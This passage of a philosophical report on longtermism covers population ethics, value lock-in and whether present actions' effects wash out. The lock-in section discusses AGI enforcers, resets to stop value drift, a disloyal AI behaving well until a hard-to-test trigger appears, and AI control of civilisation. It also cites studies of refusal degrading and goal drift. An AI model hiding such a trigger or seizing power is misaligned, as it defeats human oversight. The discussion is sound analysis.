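On the total view the ratio would be 10. The first curve flattens slowly, and a large background population brings its ratio almost to 10. The same change moves the ratio for the tanh curve, the paper's example of a bounded theory, slightly further from 10. Someone who defends a ceiling on value can therefore keep the stakes small by choosing a curve that flattens fast enough.

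The argument is more secure for theories based on average wellbeing. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that these come to agree with additive theories, on which each life contributes its own separate amount, as the background population grows. Suppose Z people exist whatever we do, with average wellbeing z, and we add n people with wellbeing w. The average changes by

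n(w − z) ÷ (Z + n).

When Z is much larger than n, this is close to n(w − z)/Z. Each added life then counts in proportion to its wellbeing minus z, so adding twice as many people does about twice as much good.

They estimate Z by counting animals. At least 100 billion wild mammals are alive at any time, and if a tenth of them die each year, more than 6 × 10¹⁷ have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Including all vertebrates over the last 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰. The whole universe is also at least 100 times larger than the part we could reach, so if civilisations are common, nearly all of them are beyond our influence.

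In one example, 10 billion people live now with wellbeing 1, and 10¹⁷ people will live later with wellbeing 2 if humanity avoids catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 50%, and the background average is 0. The figures below follow from their results and show how much wellbeing the present generation should give up to reduce the probability of catastrophe by one in 100 million.

| Theory and background population | Sacrifice worth making |
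|---|---|
| Average view, nobody else | 0.000002% |
| Average view, 10¹³ others | 0.004% |
| Average view, 10²⁰ others | 20% |
| Total view | 20% |

Perhaps a mouse should count for less than a person. Weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, with mice as the typical case, still leaves a background of about 10¹³. A background of that size raises the sacrifice two-thousandfold, which is still far less than the total view implies.

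A believer in averages could instead ignore everyone outside their own future light cone. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this makes people with the same values work against each other. In their example, Alice must create either a person with wellbeing 0, who will die before Bob makes a choice of his own, or a person with wellbeing −1, who will live after it. Bob then creates either three people with wellbeing 5 or one with wellbeing 6. If Alice makes the better first choice, Bob sees an empty future and picks the single person. She therefore creates the miserable person, because that makes Bob prefer the larger group. Both would have liked the larger group without the miserable person better. (The names are added here for clarity.)

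The average view can also imply that human survival would make things worse. If the background population is mostly animals with short, hard lives, z is probably near or below zero, and happy descendants would raise the average. But if it is mostly blissful alien civilisations, z could be so high that even very good human lives would lower the average.

### When badness has no floor

If good futures have a ceiling, bad ones might also have a floor. *Beyond Existential Risk* tests this with common-sense infernotopia, in which all the resources of the Solar System support a vast number of beings in excruciating pain throughout very long lives. A decision-maker can let this happen or build a machine that will either make the population ten times larger or bring civilisation to a painless end beforehand. If ten times as much agony is ten times as bad, the machine is worth building only if the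 chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The paper's figure, below 10%, has the probabilities the wrong way round.) If the floor were just below the original infernotopia, making the population ten times larger would hardly matter, and a much smaller chance of a painless end would justify the risk, which is hard to accept.

If the value of a future has an upper limit but no lower limit, a tiny chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of the best one. The accessible universe has roughly 10²² star systems. Suppose a utopia around one star is already close to the best possible future, while a hell gets worse with every star added. The worst future is then more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Survival has negative expected value if the chance of that worst future exceeds one in 10²², which is about the chance of correctly calling 73 coin tosses in a row. Nobody can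 responsibly claim to know that the chance is lower than that.

This is a better argument against combining a low limit on goodness with no limit on badness than it is for extinction. The total view avoids the result by letting goodness grow without limit too. Even someone who keeps the combination could reduce the danger without extinction, by making cruel values less likely to become permanent.

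### Giving priority to suffering

Negative utilitarianism reaches a similar conclusion without putting a ceiling on value, because it ranks outcomes only by how much suffering they contain. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that, on this view, a weapon able to kill everyone instantly and painlessly would be a blessing. Mogensen notes that the weapon would have to kill animals as well, since their suffering would continue if only humans died out. Human extinction might also leave the galaxies to a crueller civilisation.

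A less sweeping theory, lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, holds that happiness can make up for ordinary pain but not for the very worst pain. BioEdge (2025), a bioethics news site, quotes an argument that no amount of good could counterbalance an hour of torture, so it might be best to let an asteroid destroy the planet. Any very large future will probably contain such an hour. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* replies that the theory need not make extinction desirable all things considered, because people can combine it with other principles about value. It adds that one can reasonably deny that extinction is bad, particularly if it resulted from people choosing not to have children. In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Mogensen said he takes the arguments for extinction seriously but still favours a commitment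 to human survival.

Milder theories give suffering extra weight. Suppose a future contains 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. Survival is good if suffering counts for less than 100 times as much as happiness, and bad if it counts for more. At a weight of 150, the future is worth 100 − 150 = −50. Halving the suffering raises that to 100 − 75 = 25. These figures grow in proportion to the number of galaxies settled, so the stakes remain as large as on the total view. But whether survival is good depends on how much suffering the surviving civilisation allows.

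## What lock-in is and whether it could last

How much suffering a surviving civilisation allows depends on the values of whoever runs it. No set of values has yet prevailed for long relative to a species' lifetime, because rulers die and rivals replace them. Cruel regimes have therefore always been temporary. Lock-in could make a regime, cruel or good, last for millions of years.

### Two definitions

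In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. He defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". *Value lock-in*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, similarly describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered".

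Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject Ord's definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) because it depends on who is able to make a change. They define lock-in by uncertainty instead. An event locks in a feature of the world if the feature's long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterward. Suppose ten ideologies each have a 10% chance of dominating the distant future. An event that raises one ideology's chance to 95% locks it in, even if somebody could still reverse it.

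Finnveden and colleagues define these probabilities as the ones that would be assigned by an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but can't predict the weather or the DNA of people not yet born. An event could therefore lock something in before anyone alive realises it.

The definitions differ on the case of an immortal dictator who rules the world and could free everyone tomorrow, but never will. Ord's definition gives no clear answer, because change is easy for the dictator and impossible for everybody else. If the ruler is an AI system designed to dislike certain changes, it is hard even to say whether it "could" make them. Under the uncertainty definition, the dictator's rule is plainly lock-in. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill counts rulers who could change course but won't among the central cases the term should cover.

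A society that swings between democracy and tyranny for ever is a hard case for the definition of lock-in as a state that persists, because it never stays in one state. Ord's definition covers it if nobody can break the cycle. The uncertainty definition covers it if we choose the right feature of the future to predict. If the swings come at random, nobody can predict which government will hold power in exactly a million years. But if the two kinds of government last equally long on average, an observer can predict that people will spend about half of history under tyranny, and that share matters much more to the value of the future than who holds power on a given date.

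A thoughtful society might debate its values for thousands of years and then stop changing its mind. It would still listen to a new argument, so change remains possible and the society is not locked in by Ord's definition. It is locked in by the uncertainty definition, which does not distinguish it from a society whose founders rashly made their first guess permanent. Finnveden and colleagues admit that this is a drawback. However, if every civilisation would reach the same conclusions after enough thought, there was never much uncertainty to remove, so no event locked those conclusions in.

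The uncertainty definition is better for calculating stakes, because expected value depends on what is likely to happen, including what people are likely to choose. This report uses it from here on. Ord's definition better identifies what seems objectionable about many cases of lock-in, namely that people lose the ability to correct a mistake.

Under the same approach, value lock-in happens when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Finnveden and colleagues call it global value lock-in if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the long-run future is. Other kinds of lock-in don't require anyone to hold the values that prevail. Ord, for example, describes a dystopia that nobody wants but that persists because people can't coordinate to leave it.

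### Path-dependence, catastrophe and world government

An outcome is path-dependent if it could easily have been different had earlier events gone another way. One example is which side of the road a country drives on, though this probably won't matter in a million years. MacAskill is concerned with path-dependence that lasts for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifespan and predictably makes the future better or worse. He sees lock-in as a large degree of this persistent path-dependence, with no sharp boundary. An event that raises an ideology's chance of dominating the distant future from 10% to 20% has a persistent effect, but most people wouldn't call it lock-in.

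Society can keep changing after lock-in. MacAskill gives the example of whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after AI far exceeds human abilities. Either country might later transform its system of government, but which one dominates could still have a large and lasting effect on how good the future is.

Lock-in need not be an existential catastrophe. A lasting guarantee of basic human rights might be very good.

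Lock-in can happen without a single world power. If many independent groups set off for different galaxies, it might become permanently impossible to coordinate civilisation as a whole, which Finnveden and colleagues count as lock-in. A world government might lock in very little, since voters could keep changing its policies and even a dictator might give up power.

### How an institution could keep its values

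*AGI and Lock-in* argues that extreme stability will become technically possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. A world government that wanted its constitution to last indefinitely would have to record what the constitution means, protect the record, find loyal enforcers, keep them loyal and defeat any attackers.

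Writing is a poor way to record values because it preserves little of what the writers thought. Scholars can read the Bible, but they can't ask the people who wrote it about moral problems created by new technology. A government with AGI could instead store a mind, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI system that has discussed difficult cases at length with the constitution's founders. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The stored values could be almost anything, including a commitment to democracy, reverence for a particular religion or a ban on certain weapons.

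The government can protect the stored mind by keeping several copies. Suppose it has five, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption in any year, and it repairs them every year by following the majority. The majority will be wrong only if at least three copies fail in the same year. The probability of that is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about once in 100,000 years. With eleven copies, it is about once in 2 billion years. Modern error-correcting codes give similar protection with much less storage. The government can protect calculations too, by running each part on several machines and using the most common answer.

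This arithmetic works only if the copies fail independently. One meteor could destroy every computer in a building, so the government would have to spread its copies around the world. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

A perfect record is useless without someone to enforce it. Human officials have their own ambitions, and armies sometimes overthrow the governments they serve. AGI systems could replace both if their builders can align them, which means giving them the intended goals. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only a fairly simple version of this problem, because human-level AI would be enough and its goals would only have to be close to the founders'. The AI could also be slow and expensive, since a dominant government could ban more efficient rivals. They expect misaligned AI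 to end up in control if nobody solves alignment, so politics would probably not continue as it does today.

Even a loyal AI system that runs a country must keep learning new facts, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, learning could change them. Error correction can't catch this, because the hardware is working properly. Instead, the government could restart the original stored mind, which has learned nothing since its creation, and ask for its judgement. It could also brief several fresh copies in different ways, and investigate if their verdicts depended on the order in which they heard the evidence. Copies with less exposure to new ideas could supervise the more experienced ones, and frequent resets would limit how far any system's values could drift.

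These checks have gaps. A disloyal system might behave well until it sees a signal that is easy to recognise but impractical for testers to produce, such as the factors of a very large number. A government that feared drift enough could stop its systems from considering troubling arguments, or halt all progress in philosophy and technology. But a civilisation that halted technological progress too early might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. Resetting and testing these minds could also be a moral disaster if they are conscious.

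The government would also have to survive natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that the risk of a natural existential catastrophe is about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. They expect an AI civilisation to do much better, because it would not catch diseases or depend on crops, and it could use nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or a volcano blocked the Sun.

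Human opponents might be easier to control than they are today. In 2022, about $10 an hour could rent enough computing power to match some estimates of what a human brain does. Using that much to watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching everyone would have cost several times the world's income. If the price of computing fell a hundredfold, which has sometimes taken about a decade, the cost would be $880 per person a year. The government might not have to watch everyone so closely, since it would mainly need to stop rivals from building powerful weapons or leaving to settle space on their own. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about cybersecurity, because a centralised world might be vulnerable to a single worldwide hack.

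They have different levels of confidence in different parts of the argument.

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Institutions could store complex values without losing information | Solid |
| Builders could align AGI well enough for lock-in | Likely, given enough time and investment |
| An institution could practically eliminate internal drift | More likely than not |
| A dominant institution could survive disasters and opponents | Solid, except against aliens |
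| A civilisation could be stable on Earth for millions of years | Especially confident |
| A civilisation could be stable for a trillion years | More likely than not if it meets no aliens; at least 20% as a cautious figure |

The claims about alignment and drift deserve the most doubt. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution's risk of failure must average no more than about 1 in 1.4 million per year. A thousand years without failure would not come close to showing that the risk was so low, since an institution with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year would probably last that long too. Anyone confident in such stability must rely on theory, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. Stagnation strengthens their case for stability over millions of years, since an institution that never faces new situations has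 less to learn.

### Other ways for values to last

People could also hold on to power by living indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Long life without the copies might achieve much less. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging.

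Rulers who do die might design their successors. Most future minds will probably be digital, and their makers will be able to choose what those minds want. A dictator's citizens might then sincerely love their leader, who would have no need to spy on them. MacAskill thinks the same technology could stop moral progress in a free society. If people rarely change their minds, progress may depend on children growing up to disagree with their parents. Parents who could choose their children's values might prevent that without intending any harm.

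People may also gain the power to edit their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot could choose to become certain of a doctrine, so that no evidence would ever change their mind. Others might do something similar to prove their loyalty to a party, or because their neighbours expected it. Some edits would also remove the wish to reverse them. For example, someone who chooses to obey a teacher, and to want to go on obeying, will probably never undo the choice.

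AGI could also make promises permanent. Two countries might build their armies and police from AI systems that will always enforce a treaty between them, provided each can inspect the other's systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), point out that a country could also bind itself alone, for instance by irrevocably threatening to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt the country.

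Lock-in could happen in space without anybody seeking it. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, then whoever first occupies them can keep them indefinitely. A rule of first come, first served would favour the groups that were most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour the richest. Owners might later trade or give away their stars, but the original division would still matter. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that defenders will keep their advantage. Castles and trenches once protected defenders, but attackers eventually found ways past them. MacAskill suggests that such reversals could end at technological maturity, when no major inventions are left to make.

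A government needn't have any of these technologies at the start. It might secure itself for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 5% chance of losing control in each period, it has about a 42% chance of lasting a million years, because that takes only 17 periods. Lasting a trillion years takes 37 periods, which lowers the chance to 15%. If the 5% risk halves with each new period, the chance of never losing control is about 90%. Temporary power therefore becomes permanent only if the government's ability to keep it improves faster than new threats appear.

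Personal AI assistants might slow changes in values even if nobody intended it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has an assistant that learns its user's values and pulls the user back towards them. Suppose that the values best suited to the world move at a steady speed v and people adapt to them at rate w. The assistant pulls with strength α and updates its picture of the user at rate λ. Leaving out social influence and random changes, the equations imply that people's values end up behind the world by

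(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.01, people's values lag 21 times as far behind the world as they would without assistants. Tomašev and colleagues treat this kind of effect as a risk of value lock-in. But as long as the assistants keep learning, people's values eventually change as fast as the world does, though they remain behind it. If the assistants never update, the lag keeps growing. The model describes a possible mechanism and doesn't estimate how strongly real assistants influence their users.

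### Why past regimes failed

Many rulers have wanted their regimes to last forever, and none has. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, and Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreigners can also weaken a regime without invading. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Caplan also thinks changes of leader caused most of the ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

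New technology has often changed values. Farming brought people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Some regimes fell when their own soldiers rebelled or stood aside.

*AGI and Lock-in* answers this record by arguing that each cause of failure could disappear. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI soldiers with the right goals would not rebel, and at technological maturity no new inventions would upset the existing order. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who concludes from past failures that no regime can last. But history still gives some reason for doubt, since a future regime would have to remove all the important causes of failure at once, including any that nobody has thought of.

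Some values have lasted much longer than the governments that first adopted them. MacAskill notes that the liberal ideas in the American constitution have survived in recognisable form for nearly 250 years and gained influence. If the United States leads in advanced AI and builds those ideas into lasting institutions, its founders might turn out to have shaped the very long-term future.

### Competition

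In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) objects that immortality doesn't keep values fixed. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it still stops working properly over time. Immortality doesn't give anyone control of the world either, since immortal beings can compete with one another. Hanson thinks the only scenario in the book that might lead to permanent control is a single AI system rapidly outgrowing everybody else, and he doubts it will happen.

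*AGI and Lock-in* answers part of this objection with its idea of stored minds. Software usually fails because people change it or the systems around it, but a protected copy of the original stays the same. A government that could check its officials against such a copy would have a safeguard that no firm or nation has ever had. But the argument assumes that one institution already dominates the world, and stored minds don't explain how that would happen.

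In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this could be the most important century in history. He calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in the reasoning. He expects technology to weaken most of the forces that have brought down governments, including ageing, disorder and natural disasters. Military competition is an exception, because advanced societies could still attack one another.

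Karnofsky describes several ways in which competition might end. The first country to automate scientific research might, within months, gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of research. Major powers might divide the galaxy between them and commit to respecting the borders. Settlements in space might be too hard to attack. Each is possible, but none is likely enough to assume.

Competition might also make the distant future predictable. If the hardest-working and most aggressive beings always win, they could eventually fill the galaxy and do little except gather more resources. Hanson similarly thinks competition might select the fittest values in the long run. Under the uncertainty definition, an event that made this outcome nearly certain would be lock-in, even though nobody would have chosen the winning values. The critique is therefore stronger against deliberate lock-in than against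 lock-in in general.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies evolutionary theory to a similar problem. In its model, some AI systems use resources to help people, while others use everything to copy themselves. Helpful systems can still outcompete the others, because related systems tend to fail together and people may choose to restore the ones that helped them. This advantage shrinks if people can't tell which systems were helpful, and it may vanish once AI can recover from failures by itself. Human control can make the systems helpful for a time, but natural selection may undo this after the controls end.

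This model is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that good values will last in a world of competing AI systems. It is less of a problem for a dominant institution, because natural selection needs variation, and an institution that kept resetting its systems to the same original would allow little. Two rival powers could not safely do the same if more adaptable systems gave either of them an advantage.

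Competition from aliens might also end any one institution's dominance, in roughly a billion years by Hanson's estimate. Values that lasted until then would still easily meet the threshold for global value lock-in, which is millions of years.

### Evidence from current AI systems

Developers can't yet give AI systems values that reliably survive further training. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines models trained to refuse harmful requests and then trained a little more on harmless material. In 22 of the 40 training runs that the researchers followed closely, the model became less reliable at refusing. The models' internal states still differed between harmful and harmless requests, so the models seemed to have kept the knowledge but acted on it less.

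*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes a model trained to show compassion for animals. After further training to be helpful, it scored lower on compassion than a model that had never received the compassion training. After further training on computer code instead, its scores did not differ significantly from that model's. How badly a system's values erode therefore seems to depend on what it learns afterwards, so it is hard to be sure that they will survive a long period of unpredictable learning.

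Other methods produce sturdier values. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model at OpenAI for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction, then trained it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misaligned behaviour fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without the earlier training. On one of the medical tests, its score fell by 0.31, almost as much as the other model's 0.35. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. The comparison model also lacked some other training, so the improvement might not come from the rewards for good behaviour.

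An AI system can depart from its goal even without further training. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market, then pressed them to favour low-emission companies instead. All but the oldest model stuck to the goal for 30 rounds. But when the models took over from a weaker one that had already strayed from the goal, many continued to stray. Only GPT-5.1 consistently stuck to the goal across the experiments. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the results may not apply to the best current systems.

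These experiments cast more doubt on lock-in by institutions that keep learning than by stagnant ones. A government that never retrained its AI systems would avoid the failures that come from new training, and regular resets would erase the misleading history that caused trouble in the simulated stock market. But the government would still have to give the systems the right values at the start, because the same precautions would preserve any mistake.

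A civilisation that wanted to keep improving its technology would find it harder to preserve its values, since its AI systems might need to design their own successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, reports mathematical results on goal preservation for idealised agents but leaves open whether real systems would keep their goals over long sequences of changes. Current evidence therefore supports the claim that a changeless society could last on Earth more than the claim that a changing civilisation could keep its values across the galaxies.

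### From feasible to likely

The 20% in *AGI and Lock-in* is the probability that a trillion-year civilisation is possible, not that anyone will build one. Suppose that, if such stability is possible, there is a 10% chance that a dominant power will form, try to achieve it and succeed. The probability of lock-in by this route is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. The 10% is only an illustration, and people who agree about the technology could choose very different figures.

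MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that people will try to lock in their values. Rulers have suppressed opposing ideas throughout history, sometimes successfully. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. About 200,000 Cathars died in it, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Even people with good intentions may want to entrench their values. A liberal government, for example, might think it reckless to risk a future fascist takeover.

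People might also want lock-in for reasons other than ideology. If AGI speeds up technological and political change, people could face many wars and upheavals in their lifetimes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that leaders might build much more stable institutions just to survive. Once those institutions existed, making them last longer might take little extra effort. A very rich society could also afford stability without making anyone poor, and groups that distrust one another could have an AI system they designed together enforce a compromise. Karnofsky adds that a society would have to keep rejecting lock-in to avoid it, but might make it permanent by favouring it for only a few years.

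There are also reasons to expect less lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody might want to create an institution they could not later change themselves. They expect disagreement between powerful groups to be a bigger obstacle than cost. Most people might also reach similar moral views after enough thought, in which case early events would make less difference. The historical examples show that people often try to hold on to power, but we can't infer from them how often someone with an unprecedented chance to keep it permanently would take that chance.

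### Good and bad lock-in

Nearly everyone would want to prevent some things for ever, such as the use of a weapon that could destroy civilisation. Preventing bad values from becoming permanent may also require permanent rules, which MacAskill calls the "lock-in paradox" in *What We Owe the Future*. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Its constitution would last, but it would protect people's ability to change nearly everything else.

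Such an institution would use many of the same tools as a tyranny, including loyal AI enforcers and limits on rival powers. Its founders would have to decide which changes count as legitimate. If they let a majority abolish future elections, a later majority could end the institution, but forbidding this would make at least one of the founders' own values permanent.

MacAskill hopes that humanity will take centuries to think about its values before doing anything irreversible, a period known as the long reflection. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to arrange this, and to restrain competition in the meantime, could easily cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. He suspects that many people favour such restraint because they fear their own values would lose in open competition. He would rather let competition continue. It might eventually make one set of values dominant too,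 but he expects a central authority to do so much sooner.

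## Whether the effects of present actions last or fade

Lock-in could make features of civilisation last for millions of years, but the effects of most actions don't last nearly that long. A town that opens a library can expect its children to read more for a few decades, but it has no reason to expect that the library will make the world better rather than worse in a thousand years. This fading of an action's expected effects over time is called washing out. If expected effects shrink faster than civilisation grows, most of an action's expected value lies in the near future, and the number of galaxies humanity might settle hardly affects that value. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of some decisions wash out, but deny that this happens with every way a society could spend its money.

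The objection concerns effects that people can predict. A driver who holds up a pedestrian for a second might change who is later born, and so alter the rest of history. But the driver has no reason to think the change will be better rather than worse, so it adds nothing to the expected value of the delay.

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* gives several reasons to think predictable effects fade. Experts on politics and economics often forecast little better than chance, and their accuracy falls as they look further ahead. In some complex systems, tiny errors in measuring the present grow until long-range forecasts are useless. It is also hard to find anyone in history who foresaw the effects of their own actions even a few centuries ahead, except perhaps the founders of family fortunes.

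### Persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill reply with a recipe for finding actions whose effects would not wash out. A persistent state is a condition of the world that, once entered, is expected to last extremely long. The recipe has four conditions:

1. There are at least two persistent states.
2. They differ greatly in value.
3. The world is not yet in any of them, but may enter one in the foreseeable future.
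4. People can now change the probability that it enters a better one.

An action that meets all four has lasting expected effects, because the world itself preserves the difference.

Human extinction is their main example. Humans would almost certainly not evolve again, so their absence would last, though another species or aliens might build a civilisation in our place. On the total view, a world with people in it is much better than one without, provided their lives are good on average. People can also change the odds of extinction, for instance by tracking asteroids. The third condition fits less well because humanity already exists, so the better state must be one we have not reached yet, such as a civilisation safe enough to last. If the survivors of this century would probably die out in the next few, survival is not a persistent state.

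The other example is control of civilisation by an AI system far more capable than people, whether it seized power or inherited it from a dictator. Different systems would pursue different goals, and each could rule for as long as civilisation lasted. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, and suppose $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, each $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives. They admit no hard quantitative evidence supports these figures.

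Defenders of the argument add that if nobody can yet find an action that meets the conditions, a society could pay for research into the question or set up a fund to spend when a good opportunity appears. To defeat the argument, a critic would have to be nearly certain that no such opportunity exists now or will ever appear. This is a strong reply to someone who says only that today's options look weak. But the fund would have to keep its purpose through many changes of government, the kind of persistence the critic doubts.

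### How quickly the difference disappears

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is giving vitamin A supplements to poor children, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. He treats this benefit as one unit of value. The other is reducing existential risk, which raises the probability that a civilisation exists 1,000 years from now by some amount p.

Later events can cancel that gain in two ways. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money had saved. Or, if humanity had died out without the money, another species might have built a civilisation anyway. Let r be the combined yearly rate of these events. The chance that the gain lasts for t years is then e^(−rt). The rate r works like a discount rate, but it reflects uncertainty about whether the gain will last and does not treat later lives as less important.

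In the steady-state version of the model, humanity stays on Earth and each year of civilisation is worth a fixed amount v. If T is the number of years for which Earth remains habitable, the expected gain is

p × v × (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r,

which is close to pv/r unless r is extremely small. Tarsney sets v at 6 billion years of healthy life per year, or 600,000 units, and T at 500 million years. For p, he supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to the task. A million dollars buys about 2 trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Multiplying p by v gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. Reducing existential risk therefore beats the supplements only if r is below 0.000000012, or about one cancelling event every 83 million years.

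In the cubic-growth version, people begin to settle other stars 1,000 years from now and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Each settled star supports 300 million happy people. The expected gain becomes

p × ∫ [v + u × n(st)] × e^(−rt) dt,

where u is the yearly value of a settled star, s is the speed of settlement and n(st) is the number of stars within the distance that settlers have covered by time t. Reducing existential risk now wins if r is below 0.000135, or about one event every 7,400 years.

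| Cancelling events (r) | Gain if humanity stays on Earth | Gain if it settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 years | 0.0000012 units | 0.0000012 units |
| 1 per 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 per 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 per 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 per million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 per 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Around the threshold for settlement, making r ten times smaller makes the gain about 10,000 times larger, because the difference lasts ten times as long and settlers fill 1,000 times the volume in that time.

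For the same reason, the settlement threshold depends little on p. Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic estimate implies that $1 million reduces risk about 90 times as much as Tarsney assumes. With that figure, the threshold on Earth rises 90-fold, to about one event every 900,000 years, but the threshold with settlement only triples, to about one every 2,400 years.

Nobody knows the value of r, but low values strongly affect the average over the possibilities because their payoffs are so large. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is one in a million or lower. The expected gain is still at least 47 units. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance that settlers surround stars with computers running happy digital minds, the expected gain rises to about 160 billion units. One reviewer told Tarsney that the probability of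 such a future might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but Tarsney considers that estimate overconfident.

These gains depend on very small probabilities. The chance that the $1 million makes the difference, and does so in a future with settlement and an r that low, is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Someone more optimistic about settlement, stability and what money can achieve might put this probability at one in 100 million. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on tiny chances of astronomical payoffs.

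Tarsney's model also assumes that the expected value of a civilisation's existence stays constant over time. But a civilisation might last while drifting between good and terrible institutions. If the good and bad periods balanced, saving it would have almost no expected value. Tarsney thinks an exact balance would be an improbable coincidence. Even so, a civilisation that kept drifting might be worth far less on average than one that stayed good.

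### Why high risk makes safety worth less

Tarsney's threshold with settlement is equivalent to a risk of about 1.3% per century. Many people who work on existential risk think the present danger is much greater. Ord, for example, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that such pessimism usually weakens the case for reducing the risk.

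His argument starts from a simple model that Ord also used. Every century of human life is worth v, and every century carries the same probability of extinction, r. (Here r is a rate per century, and only extinction counts.) Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

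Suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The gain is

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk cancels out. When r is higher, the same proportional cut prevents more extinctions, but each one prevented saves a shorter future.

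| Risk per century | Value of surviving this century | Gain from halving this century's risk | Gain from cutting it by 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5v | 0.5v | 0.005v |
| 2% | 50v | 0.5v | 0.05v |
| 0.2% | 500v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only v. With 10 billion people alive throughout the century, v is a trillion years of life, which is enormous but far less than 10³⁶ lives. Removing a trillionth of the risk would do as much expected good as giving one person one more year of life.

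Assuming that later centuries are more valuable raises the value of reducing risk, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. If value grows with the cube of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 60v when the risk is 20% per century and 75 million v when it is 0.2%, where v is the value of this century. Without growth, even a 10% cut in the risk of every future century is worth only 0.56v at the 20% level.

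### The time of perils

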